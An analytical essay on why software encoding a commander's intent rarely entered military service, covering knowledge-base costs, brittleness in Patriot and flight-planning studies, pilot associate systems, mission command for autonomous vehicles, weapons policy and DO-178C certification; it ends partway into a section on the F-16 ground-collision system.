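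This investment was worthwhile in simulation because developers could reuse the knowledge. Once they had encoded how to fly a strike mission, the program could fly any number of aircraft in one exercise after another, with less attention from a human operator for each aircraft. The knowledge in a commander's intent stays useful for much less time. The general rules about bridges and attacks still apply, but the purpose of a particular river crossing is obsolete once the division is across, and the next operation needs a new entry.

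### How much the cost explains

TacAir-Soar was used only in training, so it does not count as fielded, but it is strong evidence that encoding goals and plans was affordable. DARPA funded both TacAir-Soar and the knowledge-base projects, and the Air Force helped pay to bring TacAir-Soar into training.

Planning tools from other DARPA programmes did reach real operations. DART, which checked whether logistics plans were feasible, cut a four-day job to hours, and the military used it during the 1991 Gulf War. SOFTools let special operations planners fill in templates for a mission's timing, people and resources. Fikes and Garvey report that it cut planning time to a quarter and remained in use for several years. Their history celebrates DARPA's record, so they had reason to choose successes, but they also list failures. Two ambitious air-planning programmes did not reach operational use, which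 they attribute to the difficulty of fitting them to the Air Force's existing systems. They do not blame the expense of encoding knowledge.

To reason about purpose, such as whether a division should still cross the river, a program would need broad knowledge of the kind Cyc's builders had been writing for 13 years, along with facts about the particular commander and campaign that appear in no manual. None of these projects tried to encode that knowledge, so nobody knows what it would have cost. The cost of building is therefore a plausible reason why purposes stayed in prose, but a poor explanation for why so few goal-level tools reached commanders.

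For those tools, the labour of entering each plan was probably a greater deterrent than the labour of building the library. A laboratory can spend years building a library in peacetime, but a battalion staff cannot spare six hours to describe three plans in the middle of an operation. An easier way to turn an officer's words into formal entries, such as a language model, would help most with entering plans.

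Upkeep remains largely unmeasured. In the 1998 tests the teams had between four days and a week to repair their systems before each retest, which is little evidence about upkeep over a system's whole life in service. The two strongest bridge-repair teams disagreed about what happens as a knowledge base grows. George Mason's researchers went from covering about 40 per cent of the domain to about 80 per cent in two weeks with almost no loss of accuracy, so they expected growth to continue without trouble. The Information Sciences Institute's researchers expected each addition to interact with more of the existing knowledge. For example, once a program has rules for clearing mines, its rules for fording a river have to change as well. If they were right, each change in doctrine or equipment would take more work than the last, and a unit that fell behind with the repairs would start its next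 operation with outdated rules.

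## Did encoded intent fail when the situation changed?

Keeping a program's rules up to date does not help in a situation that no rule covers. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, attribute brittleness to designers' inability to foresee everything that may happen while people use a system. If a river crossing depends on only ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the bridge is standing and whether the enemy has tanks nearby, those facts combine in 1,024 ways. Nobody writes 1,024 rules, so designers write a few dozen that mention two or three facts each and assume that the other facts won't matter.

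If no rule matches a new situation, the program does nothing, and designers can guard against that by having it call a person. A rule that matches when it shouldn't is more dangerous. A friendly fighter with a broken transponder, racing home short of fuel, meets every condition of an Aegis-style rule that treats fast, silent, unidentified aircraft as hostile. The program cannot detect that this aircraft differs from the ones the rule was meant for, because the difference lies in facts that the rule leaves out. A person who knows the rule's purpose may notice that applying it here would defeat that purpose, but a program that has only the rule cannot check for this.

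### The bridge order after the situation changes

Suppose the brigade's order to seize the bridge by 0600 went out last night in all four encodings. Since then, either the enemy has blown up the bridge, scouts have found a ford that tanks might be able to use, or the division has turned away to fight somewhere else.

| Encoding | Enemy blows up the bridge | Scouts find a ford | Division turns away |
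|---|---|---|---|
| Limits and rules | Alerts and halts continue as before | No effect | Alerts and halts continue as before |
| Task | The order still passes the grammar's checks | No effect | The "why" entry points to a cancelled task, so software can warn the battalion |
| Goal with plans | Every plan fails, and the program reports failure | No effect, because the goal names the bridge | The program keeps trying to take the bridge |
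| Purpose | The program can search for another crossing, if it knows enough about rivers | The program can compare the ford with the bridge | The program keeps trying to get the division across, unless it also holds the higher commander's purpose |

After the demolition, the rules still measure the lead company's distance from a bridge that no longer exists. The task-level order is still complete and coherent, since it names a unit, an action, an object and a time. The goal-level program does better because its success tests for the direct assault and the boat crossing now both fail, and the staff learn from the failure report that something is wrong.

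The ford is good news, but it is harder for a program to handle because no failure prompts it to reconsider. The battalion may then lose many soldiers taking a bridge the division didn't need. DARPA's bridge-repair teams encoded the kind of knowledge about rivers that software would need to compare the two crossings, so that comparison was within reach, but deciding how many casualties the bridge was worth was not.

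When the division turns away, the simple task-level order does better than the goal-level program because the order's "why" entry links it to another task in the same plan. The purpose-level program also fails, because its purpose of getting the division across is now out of date. The program could detect this only if it also included the reason for the crossing, which headquarters would have to encode and keep current. Marines get that reason from the intent two levels up.

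### How often human subordinates match the intent

A good battalion commander should manage all three changes. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, tested whether officers use intent this way. They worked with four U.S. Army battalions of infantry and armour. Each battalion commander and staff used a brigade order to write their own order, with a statement of intent, for four company commanders. The company commanders then wrote their own orders and briefed them back to the battalion commander, who could correct misunderstandings.

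An investigator read the orders and devised two unexpected situations for each battalion. In one, the company could not carry out its assigned mission, but the battalion commander's wider aim could still be achieved. In the other, the company succeeded beyond expectations, and its commander had to decide what to do next. In both cases the intent statement contained enough information to guide the decision. The battalion commanders first said what they expected their subordinates to do. The company commanders then reasoned aloud on video, and each battalion commander watched the recordings and judged whether the responses matched his intent.

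Shattuck and Woods studied four battalions. In each, four company commanders faced two surprises, which gave 32 episodes. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of the responses (53 per cent) matched their intent. Shattuck and Woods then excluded six of these. In three, the company commander had stayed in place because he misread the information, and this happened to be what his superior wanted. In the other three, the company commander's decision differed substantially from the battalion commander's, but the battalion commander had accepted it because his subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches out of 32, or 34 per cent.

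The officers who matched generally worked out where the friendly and enemy forces were, referred to the intent statement and the procedures in the order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units. Those who missed mostly did not refer to the intent. Some of them got time and distance wrong or refused to act until they knew more. Others kept to their assigned mission after an event elsewhere on the battlefield had put the larger aim at risk. The goal-level program does the same when the division turns away.

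Part of the trouble was in the intent statements. Army doctrine of the time wanted intent to describe what success would look like, but the battalion commanders often prescribed very specific methods instead. Shattuck and Woods compare such a statement to a single path through a problem. It works as long as the planners expected the obstacle and prepared a contingency for it. With any other obstacle, the subordinate needs to know which outcomes are acceptable. A programmer who encoded these statements faithfully would have recorded a method as the commander's purpose.

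Company commanders acted as their commander would want in a third to a half of these episodes, so it would be unfair for an army to insist that its software always do so. The human score to compare software against depends on what the evaluator scores. If only the action matters, it is 14 out of 32, or 44 per cent, including the three lucky matches. If the subordinate must also have understood the intent, it is 11 out of 32, or 34 per cent.

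The sample is small, and the researchers chose surprises that fell outside the plan, so the figure is weak evidence of how often intent works in ordinary operations. The test also measured agreement with a superior, not success in battle, and a company commander who disagreed may have had the better idea. Even a machine that scored 34 per cent would not be as safe as the sixteen officers, because they make different mistakes, which their neighbours may notice, while sixteen copies of one program given the same information would all make the same mistake at once.

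### What poor advice does to its user

One way to handle brittleness is to have a person decide whether to use what the machine proposes. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) tested that arrangement with 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot rerouted a simulated flight around bad weather in four cases. Ten pilots sketched their own routes, and the computer worked out fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. For the last ten, the computer proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

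The third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, exposed a flaw in the planner, which treated the weather forecast as certain. With its strictest limits, it recommended an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might well have merged, although a western route was more reasonable. One of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose the eastern one, compared with three of the ten who could ask for a suggestion and four of the ten who received one automatically.

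With groups this small, the gap between one and four could be chance. The first case is firmer evidence that the computer's suggestions changed how pilots thought. In each of the two groups that received suggestions, nine of ten pilots took the computer's route close to a storm, compared with only two of the ten who sketched routes. Most of the other sketchers left a wider margin. To draw a route leg by leg, they had to zoom in on the point where it passed the storm, and they began to wonder whether the forecast might be wrong. Both routes were acceptable, so the computer's influence did no harm here.

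The pilots who took the bad advice in the third case had not simply obeyed it. Nine of the ten who received automatic suggestions examined routes in more than one direction, more than in either other group. Several looked at the western route, rejected it because moderate turbulence was forecast near the end, and accepted the computer's suggestion without examining its risks. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. Having a person approve a machine's plan is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the plan affects which questions the person thinks to ask.

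Pilots who sketched their own routes without suggestions also made some poor choices. In the second case, four of these ten pilots went south into headwinds, which took about 3 per cent more fuel and eight more minutes, and some of them had never looked at the wind display. Of the other 20 pilots, 19 took the better northern route. In the third case, one sketching pilot went all the way round the storms and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route needed. Every route the pilots chose in the other three cases was acceptable. The planner was useful most of the time and harmful in the situation its designers had left out of their weather model.

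### Patriot over Iraq in 2003

Patriot, the U.S. Army's air and missile defence system, is an example of fielded rules being applied in conditions that did not suit them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

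John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot from the late 1970s and later led the laboratory's study of the shootdowns. According to his *Patriot Wars* (2017), an operator must authorise each shot in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. The engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to mistake for one another.

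Early studies found the engagement rules too brittle to use automatically against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, ballistic missiles left too little time for an operator to direct each step, so crews switched to automatic. The Army came out of the war convinced that the mode worked.

In 2003 Patriot did its assigned task of stopping ballistic missiles well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, counted nine such engagements, of which eight were certain successes and one was probable. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties over the same period, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The board considered a largely automatic way of operating, designed for heavy missile attacks, a poor match for those conditions. Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units,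 or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft, killing three people. The failure rate was tiny when measured against the millions of times that a battery could have observed a friendly aircraft.

The second shootdown involved a misunderstood order. After the Tornado was lost, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before any shot. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, where a ready launcher fires at a waiting target. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor's own seeker found no missile where the track had been, but it did find the F/A-18. The software executed a standing rule that conflicted with the officer's intent,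 which it had no way to represent.

### How much was rules, and how much was crew practice

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft and missiles. The developers did not fully correct the fault, and the crews' training and procedures did not account for it. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system without question. An Army board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on rote drills over judgement and considered the crews' training inadequate for so lethal a weapon. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

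The Defense Science Board added two causes besides engagement rules and crew training. The electronic system that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and batteries received little information from other radars and sometimes had only a weak link to their own battalion. The board warned that the data were often too sparse to establish exact causes. It also noted a third incident, in which an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it, so people were misidentifying targets too.

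Each shootdown required several failures at once, so a percentage for each cause would mean little. The radar and software produced the false classifications, without which the crews would have had nothing to fire at. Commanders' choice of mode and the accompanying training removed the doubt that might have stopped the launches. Hawley attributes the shootdowns mainly to these decisions by the Army and its developers, and less to the operators, who did what the Army had taught them. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and so had a stake in that conclusion, but the Defense Science Board also criticized the automatic protocol and the training of crews to trust it.

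The board's remedy was to give operators more control. Hawley doubts that this is enough, because people are poor at watching a reliable machine for hours and then intervening within seconds. A general who asked him to investigate had described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Similar incidents still occurred in later tests that gave crews unscripted situations they had not trained for.

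### Was brittleness why the other programmes stopped?

By the late 1980s, researchers had good evidence that expert systems were brittle in use. Shattuck and Woods cite a 1987 field study by Roth, Bennett and Woods of technicians working with an expert system. In 78 per cent of cases, the correct way to solve the problem differed from the one the designers had planned, and the technicians had to supply the missing knowledge themselves.

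The projects that tried to encode military knowledge had smaller versions of the same problem, such as SHAKEN's error about aviation and Disciple's failure to account for surprise. But the developers could often fix such gaps in hours or days, and the best bridge-repair programs handled a changed scenario.

Brittleness was not the recorded reason these programmes stopped. SHAKEN's users complained about how long it took to enter a plan, the Navy's shipboard planner could not run in real time, and two ambitious air-planning programmes did not fit the Air Force's existing systems. Brittleness was mostly a fear in these programmes, though a reasonable one. The lack of a recorded failure in battle proves little, because none of them got far enough to have one.

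Patriot is the best evidence that brittleness alone does not keep a system out of service. The Army fielded it knowing that its automatic mode was unreliable against aircraft, and kept it after the shootdowns with tighter control over when it could fire. No crew could have intercepted a ballistic missile by hand, but a battalion staff could plan a river crossing on a paper map, so it had much less reason to accept a planning program that might fail without warning.

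## Were commanders and pilots unwilling to delegate?

A lone fighter pilot has more use for a machine's help than a battalion staff does, because one person has to fly, watch for missiles, manage fuel and fight at the same time. From the mid-1980s, American researchers built associate systems for such pilots. An associate system infers what its user is trying to do, then offers help or acts within limits the user authorised. The researchers were asking highly trained people to hand part of their job to a machine, so any unwillingness to delegate should show up in these programmes.

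### The Pilot's Associate

The idea for the Pilot's Associate goes back to work in 1978 by John Reising, later of the U.S. Air Force's Wright Laboratory. DARPA made it one of the three applications meant to justify Strategic Computing to Congress, alongside the naval planning project at Pearl Harbor and a robot vehicle. Development began in 1986. Lockheed led a team for air-to-air missions and McDonnell led one for attacks against ground targets, while Air Force engineers in Dayton, Ohio, did most of the planning.

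The design divided the work among five cooperating expert systems. One monitored the aircraft's condition and another assessed the situation outside it. A mission planner and a tactics planner proposed what to do next, and an interface handled communication with the pilot. At first each system pursued its own objective, and the pilot sometimes received conflicting advice. Lockheed addressed this with a "plan and goal graph", which links each goal to the plans that could achieve it and each plan to the actions that carry it out. If a pilot turns hard and releases flares, the software can trace those actions to a plan for evading a missile, and the other expert systems can then advise on that plan.

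In the bridge example, this would be the goal level of encoding, but the software also had to work out which goal its user was pursuing. It did so mainly by logical deduction from the mission plan and the aircraft's capabilities.

In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated its version in a simulated cockpit. The software dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and deployed flares. The computers took 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flight. According to the Good Science Project, nobody considered this behind schedule, because much of the software was not yet running on the fastest machines and the planners expected computers to improve. The Air Force was pleased enough to aim for a version that could fly within three years.

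Sources disagree about the value of the contracts. The Good Science Project gives DARPA's awards as $13.2 million to Lockheed and $8.8 million to McDonnell, while *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (Miller and Dorneich, 2006) puts each at about $40 million. The companies' own spending accounts for part of the gap, because they agreed to pay half the development costs in the hope of an advantage in the competition for the Air Force's next fighter. With their share, the contracts come to about $26 million and $18 million. Together that is $44 million, so Miller and Dorneich may have given the cost of the whole programme as the cost of each contract. They may also have counted later Air Force money. The lower figures are the safer guide to what DARPA spent, since they come with an account of who paid what.

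By about 1991 it was clear that the Pilot's Associate would not reach a standard Air Force cockpit. The software could not recognise certain manoeuvres or accurately predict the positions that would result from them. The Air Force's own managers wrote that the field lacked good methods for reasoning under uncertainty and for modelling pilots. Money was also short. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) attributes the decline of Strategic Computing as a whole to budget cuts, which took $47.5 million from DARPA around the end of 1985, and to AI that worked in carefully defined settings but did not scale up. Neither account mentions pilots rejecting the system, which never got far enough for a squadron to accept or refuse it.

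The fighter that both companies wanted to build became Lockheed's F-22. Miller and Dorneich state that associate technology was going into it, but their only source is a 2004 web page from ISX Corporation, a contractor with an interest in the claim. They also don't say which functions the aircraft received. Some of the engineering probably carried over, since Lockheed's team learned a good deal about combining several expert systems in one program. But this is too little evidence that the F-22 infers its pilot's intent to count the Pilot's Associate as a fielded system.

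### The helicopter version

The U.S. Army followed with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, for two-person attack and scout helicopters. McDonnell Douglas, which soon merged with Boeing, led the five-year, $80 million contract. For much of its life, it was the Army's largest research and development programme. It ended in 1999 with a year of flights in a modified Apache Longbow. Miller and Dorneich count more than 90 flight tests, which put this system much closer to service than its Air Force predecessor.

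*User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) explains how the software followed the crew's intent. The designers modelled the tasks a crew could perform in the aircraft, with alternative methods for each. Before takeoff, they arranged these tasks into a network that represented the mission plan. During the flight, the crew's actions and outside events determined which tasks were marked active or complete. When the crew did something the plan did not predict, a component called the Crew Intent Estimator looked for a different task that would explain it.

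For example, the helicopter's sensors cannot detect rifle fire. But a pilot under fire will swerve, swing the weapons round and start talking on the radio, and the estimator can match that pattern to its template for meeting an unexpected enemy. The cockpit then changes to suit the new task, replacing route markings with threat symbols and zooming the map in on the area around the threats.

Four small buttons on each pilot's instrument panel displayed, in words, the software's conclusions about the current phase of the mission, the pilot's main task, the copilot's main task and the associate's own. If one was wrong, the pilot could press that button to correct it.

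Eight pilots, flying in four crews, tried the system in a Boeing simulator in February and March 1998, after nearly 25 hours of training each. They flew some missions with the full associate and others with only the advanced sensors and automation underneath it, so the comparison isolated the software that reasoned about tasks. Average workload on a standard scale fell from 57 without the associate to 46 with it. The pilots also rated themselves about half a point more effective with it on a five-point scale. They judged that the software frequently recognised a clash with an unexpected enemy, but occasionally reported one when they meant to fly past the enemy. They could switch off any display function before or during a mission, but all eight left everything on.

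These results count against the idea that pilots will not tolerate a machine that sometimes guesses their intent wrongly. The evidence is limited, though, because there were only eight pilots, the figures are their own ratings, and Miller and his co-author worked for the companies building the system. The estimator covered only the response to an unexpected enemy, and it needed better ways to distinguish this from a planned attack, in which a crew may manoeuvre and aim in much the same way but for a different purpose.

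The trial also left out the part of the design that would have tested delegation, because the team lacked the time and money to implement it in the simulation. The full system was to divide tasks between the crew and the software, choosing among arrangements that the pilots had approved beforehand. When the crew sighted an enemy, for instance, the copilot might write the report, the software might prepare it for the copilot's approval, or the software might send it alone. The eight pilots accepted software that rearranged their screens, but they had no chance to let it act for them.

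### What aircrew would hand over

By 2006 there had been more than 15 associate programmes in at least five countries, at a total cost that Miller and Dorneich conservatively estimated at $240 million. They call their conclusions about these programmes opinion, but Miller had worked on most of the major ones. Their first lesson was that designers have to leave the user in charge. Most of the programmes encountered what they describe as "conservative, mistrusting and risk-adverse pilots". Operators were often unwilling to use an associate in realistic settings unless they could control or at least override it.

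The designers responded with pre-authorisation, in which pilots specified which actions the system could take and how independently, usually on the ground before a mission. Some later designs, including the Army's helicopter, also let pilots correct the software in flight. A pilot could, in effect, tell it that he did not intend to attack and that it should stop helping him do so. Such controls limit how much work the system can save, because automation saves work only by taking some direct control away from the user. A pilot who insists on approving every action still has most of the work to do. The animated paper clip in Microsoft Office was the most fully deployed associate that Miller and Dorneich could name.

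Aircrew had stated the same condition at a workshop in Cambridge in 1994. Taylor and Reising (1995), in *The Human-Electronic Crew*, report that they did not object to an electronic crew member as long as it never surprised them and they were always in charge. One of the papers describes a British Mission Management Aid for future attack aircraft. Nine aircrew watched a demonstration and chose how much authority the machine should have over each task:

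| Task | Authority the aircrew would give the machine |
|---|---|
| Basic monitoring | Act without informing the pilot |
| Most other tasks | Act and tell the pilot |
| Changing the route | Wait for the pilot's instruction (eight of the nine) |

The aircrew immediately accepted that the machine could take responsibility for managing fuel and time, but nearly all of them resisted letting it do the same for the aircraft's position or electronic warfare. Their reasons were mostly practical. Two objected that the suggested routes did not account for factors they would have considered, such as the weather. Many doubted that the sensors would supply good enough data, partly because of their experience with existing radar warning receivers. Better information could resolve both complaints.

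The aircrew in this demonstration only watched a scripted scenario, so they were predicting what they would accept. Such predictions are unreliable. Miller and Dorneich found that users' first ideas about how they wanted to interact with an associate often changed after they had used a working one for even a short time.

Some pilots delegate too readily. At the same workshop, Miller and Victor Riley of Honeywell reported experiments with a simple computer game in which players had two tasks and could automate one. When the automation began to fail, university students quickly took over, but more than a third of the airline pilots left it running throughout the failures. The pilots' workload did not affect how much they relied on it. Patriot's crews, whom the Army had taught to trust their system, made the same kind of mistake in 2003. Pilots probably learn how far to trust automation from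 their training and from the systems they fly, so a refusal in 1994 was not necessarily permanent.

Commanders had other reasons for caution. Group Captain G. A. Miller of the Royal Air Force, who gave the workshop's keynote address, had commanded a Tornado squadron. He had let his crews fly low through bad weather on terrain-following radar only because the pilot could monitor it and take over. Commanders who did not trust a system, he said, imposed restrictive rules of engagement, such as requiring pilots to see a target before attacking it. But politicians also use those rules to control events on the battlefield, so he expected trustworthy machines to make commanders more confident of success without giving them much more freedom to act.

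### Can mission command extend to a machine?

Armies that practise mission command already delegate a great deal to people. Whether they could do the same with machines depends on what makes delegating to people reasonable. NATO and the American, British, Australian and Canadian armies all list mutual trust among the principles of mission command.

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue for extending the practice. Much of the debate about autonomous weapons has centred on "meaningful human control", which they define as an operator directly overseeing a system and being able to intervene. They consider this impractical in war because an enemy can jam the link between operator and machine, and because constant supervision slows the machine down when its speed is what makes it useful. Under meaningful human command, the commander would state an intent, set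 limits on risk and specify when the machine should report back, and the machine would decide how to carry out the task.

Hepworth and colleagues test this against six principles of mission command. Bunker found in 2020 that machines could accept risk but could not take part in mutual trust, and that the other four principles (shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative) applied only in part. They change the four partial ratings to "yes" but qualify two of them. Shared understanding becomes the commander's "functional confidence" in the machine, and the machine may show initiative only within set bounds. They keep Bunker's "no" for mutual trust.

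The case for these changes rests on a fictional story. An uncrewed vehicle must take a wounded soldier to surgery, and the commander tells it to put concealment before speed. If a detour will add more than 5 per cent to the journey, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. Dust slows it down, adding 2 or 3 per cent, and it handles this alone. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, finds it has no signal and takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the message later and approves.

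Most officers would probably want a human driver to do the same. The order did not cover a lost signal, so the vehicle used the mission's purpose to decide what to do. But the story cannot show that a real machine would choose well, because both the problem and the happy ending are invented. In another version, the detour could lead an enemy drone to the field hospital. The vehicle also understands a spoken order easily, although Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that a real one would need the commander's intent, the constraints and the available actions in a form it could act on. Their argument therefore assumes a solution to the problem researchers on formal intent have worked on since the 1980s.

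A lack of mutual trust may matter less when the subordinate is a vehicle. A captain who doesn't trust the colonel to accept an honest mistake will avoid departing from orders. Fear of blame doesn't deter a vehicle, so it can take the initiative without that trust.

The commander's trust in the subordinate is harder to replace. It grows out of training together and depends on the subordinate having to answer for the decision. An army can question, retrain or punish a captain, but punishing a vehicle would achieve nothing. Hepworth and colleagues argue that people always make the decisions that lead to a machine's deployment, so those people remain responsible. An inquiry would then know whom to question, but the commander would still have to answer for a choice that no person made, and a cautious commander might reasonably delegate less.

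Authority was already a difficulty inside the helicopter, because with two people on board, the software might help one of them by directing the other. Miller and Riley concluded that the software would have to distinguish between passing on a superior's command and making its own suggestion. Future officers seem to care about authority too. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study by Lushenko and Sparrow in which American military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where people directed the machines than the reverse.

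Devitt, who introduced the term "meaningful human command" to this debate in 2023, made a more modest proposal. She suggested advance control directives, modelled on the instructions that patients leave about their medical care, which would set out the actions a system may take in a range of scenarios. The directives are close to the pre-authorisation that designers of associate systems had developed by working with pilots. Like a library of plans, they would cover only the scenarios that somebody foresaw.

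### Legal duty, official policy and personal distrust

Miller and Dorneich give a legal reason for keeping a person in charge, stating that the laws of war require a human to make the final decision to use force. This claim goes further than settled law. The treaties require attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, weigh expected harm to civilians and take precautions. They do not explicitly require a person to approve each shot, and governments disagree about whether the other duties imply such a requirement. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons has replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and there is still no agreed definition of a fully autonomous weapon.

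American policy allows more delegation to machines than Miller and Dorneich's statement suggests. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and a commander can exercise judgment by choosing where and when to activate a weapon, without approving every target.

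The directive defines autonomous weapons as those that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not ban them, but it requires senior officials to review them before formal development and again before fielding. The reviewers include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent. In 2026, Hepworth and colleagues still treated the 2023 text as the source of the most commonly cited definition.

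Weapons exempt from the review include those that operators supervise and that defend crewed ships or bases against attacks too sudden or too large for people to handle one by one. Aegis in its automatic modes and Patriot against ballistic missiles are examples. Armed forces will therefore delegate even a lethal decision when a person could not make it in time, the decision is narrow, and waiting would probably mean losing the ship or base. A division choosing where to cross a river meets none of these conditions.

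The law and the directive are also largely irrelevant to most of the tools meant to represent a commander's intent. A program that drafts a plan for officers to read does not select or engage targets, so the directive does not require senior review, and the officers remain responsible for the orders they issue. Official rules therefore cannot explain why battalion planning tools did not enter service.

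There is little direct evidence that personal distrust kept formal representations of intent out of most fielded systems, though it could have. SHAKEN's users objected to slow plan entry, and the helicopter pilots left their associate switched on. Distrust did affect how designers built associate systems, and this may have weakened the case for buying them. Each approval that designers added to reassure pilots took up some of the attention the system was meant to free, which reduced the benefit of an expensive system.

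## Did testing and certification keep them out?

The Army's helicopter associate made more than 90 test flights, all in a modified aircraft with selected crews. Before an ordinary squadron can fly with such software, engineers outside the project have to approve the design as safe, and testers have to try it with ordinary crews. These requirements are strictest for software that flies an aircraft or controls a weapon, and a short list of rules can meet them far more easily than a planning program can.

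### What engineers must show before software flies

An aircraft is airworthy if it is safe to fly within its approved limits. The Department of Defense's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2014), a handbook usually cited as MIL-HDBK-516C, collects the criteria for all military aircraft, crewed and uncrewed. Its chapters range from structures and propulsion to system safety and computer software. The handbook is only guidance, so engineers select the criteria that apply to a particular aircraft and agree on a standard and a method of proof for each. The U.S. Air Force calls the resulting set, with any exemptions, the certification basis. Once the engineers have shown that the aircraft complies with it, an independent authority may approve the design.

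In system safety analysis, engineers list the hazards, such as flying into the ground, trace the failures that could contribute to each, and estimate how likely and severe the result would be. The severity determines how much proof the software needs. Civil aviation has a standard for this, DO-178C. According to LDRA's *The adoption of DO-178C in military applications*, military manufacturers often write it into contracts because their suppliers already know it, although the military's own rules differ in places. LDRA sells software-testing tools, so it has an interest in wider use of the standard.

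Under DO-178C, engineers assign software to one of five levels. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) describes the scale of severity behind the levels, and Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* explains how testing grows with them:

| Level | Worst result of a failure | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as several deaths and the loss of the aircraft | As for B, and each condition in a decision must be shown to change the result by itself |
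| B | Hazardous | As for C, and every decision must come out both ways |
| C | Major | As for D, with abnormal inputs as well, and every statement in the code must run |
| D | Minor | Tests of each requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

Engineers must also trace each requirement through the design to the code and the tests. Suppose software must warn the pilot when fuel falls below 1,000 pounds. The engineers link that requirement to the code that compares the fuel reading with 1,000 pounds and to tests at 999 and 1,001 pounds. At Level C or above, they would also test what happens when a broken gauge sends invalid readings. They also trace each line of code back to a requirement. If a line has no requirement, either somebody forgot to write one or the line should be removed.

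Operational testing comes later, when ordinary troops use the system in realistic conditions. Testers judge whether it is effective in combat, suitable for its users and able to survive attack. Congress created the Pentagon's office for this, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), in 1983. A letter from members of Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), traces the decision to scandals including rifle malfunctions in Vietnam and the failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. According to DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, the operational test rules apply to everything the Pentagon acquires, so they can cover software used only on the ground.

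### Why a rule passes more easily than a plan

Twenty yes-or-no conditions can combine in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. A computer testing one case a second would finish in about 12 days. But someone also has to decide the right response in each case, and an officer who took five minutes per case would need more than 40 years of full-time work.

A rule avoids this labour because anyone can work out the correct result for any case by reading it. Suppose a rule treats a radar track as hostile only when all 20 of its conditions hold. Even the strictest level of DO-178C requires testing only 21 of the million possible cases, one in which every condition holds and 20 in which a different single condition fails.

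A planner has no such list of expected results. If it builds a plan in five steps and has four options at each step, it can produce 1,024 different plans for each situation, or more than a billion pairings of situation and plan across the million situations. Several plans may be good, and competent officers may disagree about which. In Shattuck and Woods's experiment, battalion commanders accepted some decisions quite unlike their own. So engineers can write the requirement "propose a crossing that serves the commander's purpose", but they cannot trace it to a test with an agreed pass mark.

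Real operations have many more than 20 conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists weather, terrain, bystanders, enemy actions and friendly units among the things that vary, and estimates that there are billions to trillions of possible combinations. It also says that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, subjective or untestable.

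Testers can run fewer cases by choosing them well. With 20 yes-or-no conditions, eight cases can cover every combination of values for any two conditions. Those cases catch faults that depend on one or two conditions but can miss a fault that needs four at once, and each Patriot shootdown in 2003 required several failures together. Measuring how much of the code the tests have run is less useful for a planner than for a rule. A planner's search procedure may be short enough for a few tests to run every line, but its behaviour depends on the plans in its library and the situation it meets. The Department of Defense warns that such coverage does not necessarily show whether testing of the whole system is adequate.

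Its guidebook recommends running huge numbers of cases in fast simulation, then choosing the most informative for live trials. Simulations can cover so many cases only because they simplify the world, while live trials are accurate but too slow and expensive to cover more than a few. If the two disagree, the testers repair the simulation and repeat the runs. An authority approving a planner therefore has to judge whether a sample is good enough. It can make that judgement, but defending it after an accident is much harder than defending a completed list of requirements and tests.

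### The ground-collision system that passed

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System shows how software that takes the controls from a pilot gets approved. A disoriented or unconscious pilot can fly a sound aircraft into the ground. The U.S. Air Force counted 87 F-16s and 69 lives lost this way from 1979, when the fighter entered service, until the system began moving from the laboratory to the fleet.

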